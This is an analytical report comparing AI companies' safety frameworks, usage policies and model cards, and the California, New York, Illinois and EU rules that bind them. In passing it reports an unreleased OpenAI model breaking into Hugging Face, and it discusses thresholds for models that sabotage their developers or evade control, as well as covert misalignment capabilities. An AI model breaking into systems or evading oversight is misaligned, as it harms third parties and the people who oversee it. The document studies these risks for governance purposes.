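# Corporate AI safety frameworks, usage policies and model cards: what they commit to, how they are revised and how often they are enforced

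## The three kinds of document and what makes each binding

Companies that build large AI models publish three kinds of safety document. A model card or system card comes out with a model and describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with the company's models. A safety framework sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) publish all three.

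The company writes all three kinds of document, which makes them look more alike than they are. A model card describes a product and by itself binds nobody. A usage policy is a contract term that binds anyone who uses the models under the company's terms, including private users, app developers and governments. A safety framework is a promise by the company about its own conduct, and until recently no law required the company to keep it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution belong to none of these kinds because they are written for the model and describe how it should behave.

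### Model cards and system cards

The model card originated in a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should include a short document giving its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people and different conditions. A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance for one group. The paper's worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments, both small by present standards. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as its filters and monitoring. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

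A model card usually sets no rules, though readers can criticize it for errors or omissions. Any legal force it has comes from laws against misleading statements or laws that require a company to publish a card.

### Usage policies

OpenAI's 2021 use case guidelines are an early example of the second kind of document, the usage policy. They listed which applications OpenAI would accept from developers building on GPT-3, its language model at the time. Present-day policies apply to every customer and are binding because the terms of service incorporate them. Customers accept the terms when they open an account, and a breach gives the company grounds to warn, limit, suspend or ban them. When a company releases a model for download, a licence binds users instead, but it is harder to enforce because the company cannot switch off a copy running on somebody else's computer.

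The contract is between the company and the customer. If a customer harms someone, for example by making a fake intimate image of her, that person is normally not a party to the contract and cannot use it to make the company act. The company usually keeps the right to enforce the policy but accepts no duty to do so. A customer who thinks a ban was a mistake has to rely first on whatever appeal the company offers.

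### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that first version defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections Anthropic would need for each. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This is an if-then commitment, in which a company names in advance the step it will take once a model reaches a described level of ability, called the capability threshold.

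Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks, put the necessary protections in place, and publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists three signatories that already had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such frameworks. On that count, at least four of the sixteen signatories had not produced one. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for failing to do so.

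The checks on a voluntary framework are mostly internal. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. Reputation is an external check. Williams and Freund think the pause commitment mattered mainly because of reputation, since deploying a model without adequate protections would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. But a company can also change its commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

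### Which promises have become legal duties

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as the first state statute specifically on the safety of the most advanced models. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The central section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protections, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

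The words "comply with" turn a company's promises into duties, but the company still decides what to promise. The Act requires it to describe the thresholds it uses but sets no thresholds or minimum level of protection. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need permission, and the new text may be weaker than the old one. Vague wording also makes a breach harder to prove, especially a discretion clause, which lets the company judge for itself whether it has met a rule.

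SB 53 also covers model cards and usage policies, though it requires less of usage policies. A company that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, and a model card or system card can serve as this report. A large company must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. For usage policies, the Act requires only that the report give any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". It does not require the company to enforce those restrictions against customers.

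The subject matter is also narrow. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in the legislation archive AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Most of the everyday misuse that usage policies forbid falls far short of this definition.

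Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. An amendment cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so critics who have already alleged violations cannot take them to court themselves. Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. The whistleblower rules are important because much of the evidence is not public. Employees who work on such risks may report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

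Companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law. OpenAI (2026) announced one on May 28, 2026, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and that its purpose is to meet "baseline legal requirements"; the older document also covers practices that go beyond them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The duty to comply therefore applies most clearly to the less familiar document, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the better-known one. The Act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a state lawyer could argue that both documents fit. The company could answer that it has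 designated only one. The ban on misleading statements is broad enough to cover what a company claims about either.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The framework duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly identical to California's, including the 30-day rule. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" it, and this difference may matter in a dispute. New York also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California,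 and lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment brought penalties closer to California's by cutting both maximums to a tenth of their original level, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois generally took the stronger version where the California and New York laws differ; its law has California's whistleblower protections, which New York's Act lacks, and New York's higher penalty for repeated violations. The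 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins only in 2028.

The audits also begin in 2028. Each year, a large company must hire an auditor and give it the unredacted documents it needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. California and New York have no equivalent requirement and rely on the Attorney General, incident reports and employees to reveal broken commitments.

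The federal government could oppose all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws may conflict with an executive order in which President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order does not repeal a state statute, but SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

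#### The European Union

The European route is less direct. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined the same month, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. Signatories agree to write a framework, carry out the measures in it, and give the EU's AI Office access to it. When they change the framework, they must add a changelog explaining how and why, and give the office the new version within five business days. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see less than the regulator does. OpenAI's new text also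 serves as its public summary.

The AI Act's fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under its timetable, the European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2, 2026, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
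|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in October 2026 | In force | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, framework duty from 2028 | Open to signature; the Commission can fine under the AI Act |
| Company must publish | Framework and a report for each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | The same, plus audit results | Summaries, where necessary |
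| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | Yes, if it signed |
| When the text changes | New text and reasons within 30 days | The same | The same | Changelog; new version to the AI Office within five business days |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The state penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Several violations could add up to more, but a large company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit by an attorney general than about the money.

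### Three questions, three kinds of evidence

Three questions about these documents are easily confused. The first is what a company has written, which anyone can check by reading the current text and comparing it with earlier versions. The second is whether the company does what it has promised about its own conduct. The evidence for that includes release dates compared with test dates, incident reports, employees' accounts and, from 2028 in Illinois, audits. The third is whether the company enforces its usage policy against customers, and the evidence there consists of counts of bans, individual cases and tests in which outsiders try to break the rules. A company can have a strict usage policy and ban hardly anyone, or ban many accounts while missing a deadline in its own safety framework. The new state laws mainly cover the company's promises about itself. They add very little on enforcement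 against customers, where the public still depends largely on what companies choose to report and what outsiders can find out.

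## What safety frameworks commit a company to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the risks that safety frameworks cover, their capability thresholds, evaluations and their timing, deployment safeguards, security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), conditions for halting, and arrangements for accountability and updating. Two companies can address all of these and still commit to very different things. For example, one may have to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, while the other only has to explain why it continued.

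Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI has both the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose version 2 dates from April 15, 2025, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties and which dates from May 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon publish their own frameworks, and readers cannot infer those companies' commitments from the wording of these three texts.

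OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two causes: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a coming model called Astra was close to the highest cyber threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, describes new reviews and containment rules. Version 2 of the framework therefore remains the text to read, although OpenAI's stated practice now goes beyond it in places.

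### Risks and thresholds

The three texts define catastrophe differently. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, uses the same figures as California's law, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count as catastrophic under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

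OpenAI tracks a capability in the Preparedness Framework only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also lists persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in version 2. Each area has two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger.

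| Risk area | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons; replacing scarce experts in developing new ones | High: helping novices create known threats. Critical: helping an expert create a new one, or doing all the work without people | Three tiers; the upper two match High and Critical |
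| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Three tiers; the upper two closely match High and Critical |
| Automated AI research | Replacing the company's whole research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Comes under loss of control |
| Models that act against their developers | Wide access combined with a plausible ability to commit serious sabotage | No threshold; OpenAI is still researching the area | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
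| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | Covered, but without settled tiers |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be crossed in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, making two years' progress in one, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. For example, if computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

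OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a larger speedup. An advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, would have to take about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and OpenAI would have to sustain that pace for several months. A research agent better than any human scientist would also meet the threshold. Anthropic's speed threshold looks easier to meet, but Anthropic specified in July 2026 that a model has not crossed it if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level.

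### Promises, aims and room for judgement

Of the three texts, the Preparedness Framework has the clearest if-then commitments. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not contain that standard, so OpenAI would have to write it before resuming development, and nobody outside the company has to approve the standard.

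Anthropic's safety framework separates what the company promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The central table lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and industry-wide recommendations in another, and most of the more demanding safety standards are in the industry column. Anthropic aspires to meet those standards but does not commit to doing so alone. Its firmest commitments are to publish information and follow procedures, such as issuing a Risk Report, explaining why the benefits justify the risks, and recording changes.

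| Clause | Wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model reaches High | "required to have robust and effective safeguards" | A duty, with OpenAI judging what is effective |
| OpenAI: model reaches Critical | "halt further development" | A duty, until OpenAI specifies the missing standards |
| OpenAI: outside capability tests | "when available and feasible" | A duty only if OpenAI decides that the case warrants it |
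| OpenAI: advice from outside experts | "may solicit" | An option |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | "will publish" every 3–6 months | A duty with a date |
| Anthropic: outside review of those reports | "work toward a practice" | An aim, with a duty in limited cases |
| Anthropic: industry-wide recommendations | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | No duty |

Some clauses commit a company to less than they appear to. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore drop a safeguard and still keep the promise by reporting the change, though it is also expected to make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. Readers would learn about the change, generally in a later Risk Report, but could not hold Anthropic to the original safeguard.

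Goals that a company does not treat as binding can still produce results. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such finds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set the goal in February 2026 and completed it on October 6, ahead of the January 1, 2027 target. Anthropic itself assessed whether it had met the goal.

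The verb "expect" also weakens the commitment in OpenAI's text. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, while that update was still pending. This did not break a promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

OpenAI has set stricter rules outside the framework. As Constantin reported, the company now requires close monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to computing needs. In November OpenAI added that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research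 to internal use and from there to release. These rules may matter more in practice than anything in version 2, but OpenAI announced them in blog posts and interviews, and the framework's procedure for changes does not clearly cover them.

### Evaluations and the evidence they produce

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties evaluations to deployment. It covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed, including every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents (models that act with some independence) that are used only internally, if they are a substantial advance. The model first goes through automated tests. Testers are supposed to use a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because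 better techniques may appear later.

For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance which score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. Reaching that score does not automatically mean the model has crossed the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the score with other evidence and can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation. The Frontier Governance Framework keeps this approach and adds a precaution that OpenAI has at times taken, which is to treat a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out.

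Anthropic reports its models' risks mainly on a schedule. Each Risk Report covers its publicly deployed models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or of automated research. A new release needs a separate analysis only if Anthropic finds it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model is riskier. The model could already have been in use for some time by then.

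The policy asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but names no test that a model must pass. Anthropic argues that the science is too young to set the tests in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates such an argument. Its chapter on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that their known faults are unlikely to do much harm. The chapter also lists limitations, including that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

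Outsiders can challenge a particular claim in an argument like this more easily than they can challenge a bare assurance. But there is no agreed standard for telling a strong argument from a weak one. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ widely on what good risk assessment is. It would prefer third parties to judge, but until someone gives them that role, it judges its own argument.

### Safeguards and the security of model weights

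Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High capability, it has to write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. For the risk of malicious users, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims: that the model won't give dangerous help, that monitoring will catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the risk of a misaligned model, it can argue, for example, that the model cannot act on its own, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it lacks the permissions needed to do harm.

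ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged version 2 better than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That goes slightly too far. OpenAI does have to choose a way to measure each safeguard and a level of effectiveness that it must reach. But OpenAI picks that level case by case, and can summarize or redact the results when it publishes them. The objection holds on the main point, because a reader cannot work out from the framework how safe is safe enough.

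For the security of models at the High capability level, the Preparedness Framework states that OpenAI "will require" layered defences, multi-factor authentication, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and regular outside audits. But this firm wording is in an appendix that OpenAI describes as illustrative. The list also does not specify which attackers the defences must be able to stop, such as criminal groups or foreign intelligence services.

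Anthropic describes attackers mostly in its recommendations to the industry, which do not bind it. For models that could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels on the research organisation RAND's scale. For biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3 and apply them to more uses. It amended the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research and logs of all critical development work. A company could meet all of Anthropic's firm security promises and still fall short of what Anthropic recommends to the industry.

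### When a company must stop, and how competitors change the answer

OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a risk area if another company releases a model at High or Critical in that area without comparable safeguards. This allowance is separate from OpenAI's duty to halt at Critical, which does not mention competitors. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

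The last condition gives little protection if the other company has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then remove most of its own and still be more protective. That leaves mainly the condition on overall risk, which may also be easy to satisfy once a dangerous model is available, because a second one may add little risk. Separately, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one of its four considerations is the risk already present from other companies' models. The framework does not require a public acknowledgement when the group takes this into account.

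Anthropic's competitor clauses run in the opposite direction. Other companies' conduct can oblige it to do more, in three scenarios:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
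- **All competitors at that level are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence of this, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay as needed to do so.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" refers only to models past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so neither duty to delay applies to a model below that threshold, however dangerous it is in other ways. Even above the threshold, Anthropic may have no duty to delay. If three companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. This may well be the most likely situation in a close race.

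Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but any company in a race can make it, including a careless one. If Anthropic's reason for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of the competition and to have the Risk Report approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of the board. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it may still pause when the policy does not require it to.

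All these clauses depend on one company being able to find out what another is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and will have to use its best judgement. OpenAI has described the same problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it had paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a set level of capability.

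Under the proposal, the levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the levels. For now, a company applying a competitor clause has to rely on its own estimate of the competitor.

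### Who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the decisions. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions "where necessary". The framework does not require the board to approve a release in advance.

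At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together, and the officer also interprets the policy. The board and the Trust afterwards receive the decision, the full Risk Report and the internal criticism of the report, but they must approve the decision only in the competitor case. At least 200 employees must receive the report without redactions, so many people inside the company could tell if the public version were misleading.

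Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and its redactions keep readers from judging its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism, including of how the company treated them, but they can't block a model. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, but doesn't promise to wait for those comments before it acts.

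Neither company needs outside consent to change its framework. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI reviews that framework at least once a year but may leave it unchanged. It assigns the process for revising the Frontier Governance Framework to its legal department and promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

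### A worked example: a model that can carry out cyberattacks

A new, unreleased model that could run a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended network would meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. The following steps would then apply under the Preparedness Framework. Italics mark the points at which OpenAI judges itself.

1. *OpenAI decides whether the framework covers the model.* A frontier model meant for release is an easy case. In an ambiguous one, the Safety Advisory Group decides.
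2. Staff run the automated cyber tests. *OpenAI has chosen the tests and the scores that count as a warning.*
3. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group. *The group decides whether the model has reached High,* or whether it needs more evidence. Outsiders test the model only *if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it* and suitable testers are available.
4. At High, three duties follow. OpenAI needs the listed security controls while it develops the model, safeguards against misuse before it releases it, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI decides what counts as large-scale,* since the framework does not define it.
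5. Staff write the Safeguards Report. *The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk,* and may take competitors' models into account.
6. *The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.* The board can reverse the decision.
7. OpenAI publishes its test results, its reasons and information about the safeguards. *It decides what to redact.*

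If further training enables the model to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, it reaches the Critical level. OpenAI again decides whether the model has reached this level. If it has, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it writes and approves itself. It must also have safeguards in place during any later development, even if it never plans to release the model. When OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra in August 2026, it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security.

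Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the same model would move from tier 2 to tier 3, which is described in almost the same words as Critical. But OpenAI applies the same rule at every tier, with no specific safeguard or halt attached to any of them. It may continue developing the model, use it internally and release it if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It must document its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions in which they would no longer hold. For models that stay inside the company, the framework covers only the risk that they get around oversight, and only in some cases. OpenAI promises to halt at Critical only in the Preparedness Framework, which California law may not require it to follow.

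Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so neither level of ability triggers anything by itself. The model could still come under the policy in other ways. *If Anthropic finds it significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed,* it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks when it releases it. If the model also has wide access to sensitive systems and some capacity to deceive, *Anthropic may decide that it meets the threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings,* since skill at breaking into computers would help a model commit sabotage. Anthropic would then describe the model's abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report. *The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether that is adequate.*

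The policy would require Anthropic to stop only if the model also crossed the threshold for automated research and one of the competitor scenarios applied, though Anthropic could pause voluntarily. Its usage policy would still apply to customers who tried to use the model for attacks, and its separate Frontier Compliance Framework must address the catastrophic cyber risks that California's law covers. But as the two companies' own policies are written, Anthropic could continue developing a model that OpenAI would have to stop developing, provided Anthropic published what its policy requires.

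## What usage policies forbid and require of customers

Usage policies cover many things that no safety framework mentions, such as fake reviews, plagiarism and the ranking of job applicants. Two of the main policies are new. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20.

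### The texts in force

Anthropic's policy has three tiers. The Universal Usage Standards apply to every customer and every use, and list forbidden acts under 15 headings. Many entries are specific. One forbids customers from setting up networks of websites that pose as independent sources so that search engines or AI systems repeat their claims. A new entry forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards the models. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, Anthropic will enforce this rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

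The High-risk Use Case Requirements allow risky uses under certain conditions. They cover recommendations in 11 areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status, such as asylum. They also cover machines that act on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone. The Additional Use Case Guidelines cover chatbots, products for minors, agents, and software in Anthropic's directories.

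OpenAI groups its rules by aim, under headings such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy". Most entries are short phrases, such as "Real money gambling", with no examples or exclusions, so customers have more to interpret.

OpenAI's rules on training other models are much longer. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to produce training material for a model intended as an alternative to OpenAI's. They also may not score another model's answers or filter its data for that purpose, even if somebody else does the training. They may not try to extract protected reasoning, the hidden step-by-step working behind an answer. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) links the new wording to a coordinated extraction attempt that OpenAI disclosed in September.

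The scope of these rules fits a commercial purpose better than the safety purpose OpenAI gives for them. OpenAI argues that training on a model's outputs can pass on its abilities without its safeguards. But that would be equally true of any capable model trained this way, and the ban covers only substitutes for OpenAI's products.

The two companies treat several common uses differently:

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
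|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Allowed, within rules against deception | Forbidden |
| Sexually explicit writing for adults | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Real-money gambling | Not listed | Forbidden |
| Helping police decide whom to investigate | Forbidden | Needs OpenAI's approval |
| Training another model on outputs | Needs Anthropic's authorization, whatever the model | Forbidden if the model would be an alternative to OpenAI's |
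| Telling people that a chatbot is AI | Required | No general duty, but deceit and impersonation are forbidden |

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 17, 2024, and applies to the Google products that refer to it. Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* (2024) describes four groups of rules, on dangerous activities, security, objectionable content and misinformation, and says Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary and artistic work. Anthropic instead writes exceptions into particular rules. For example, its rule against impersonation excludes clearly disclosed parody.

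xAI, the maker of Grok, now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since August 14, aims to "maximize your control" over the service, a phrase very close to one in OpenAI's policy. It requires use to be lawful, responsible and "safe for humanity".

### How 30 policies compared in 2024

Usage policies already varied widely in early 2024, when Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, made the first detailed comparison. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) covers 30 companies and research groups that build models, 19 of them based in the United States. Klyman started with an existing list of developers and looked for binding restrictions in each one's terms of service. If the terms contained none, Klyman checked the licence of the developer's main model, and then any separate document that the terms or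 licence made binding.

Klyman read each of the 30 policies line by line and listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, which produced 127 restrictions. Klyman then scored each policy 1 for a restriction if it contained nearly identical wording, and 0 if it did not.

All 30 policies prohibited unlawful content. The next most common subjects were false information and harassment, each addressed in 26 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and child abuse each appeared in 21. Only nine policies restricted political content, eight restricted medical advice, and seven mentioned weapons. Klyman infers from the prominence of false information that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be right, but the figures are weak evidence for it, because a ban on unlawful content already covers child abuse material wherever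 it is illegal, while false information is often legal and has to be prohibited separately.

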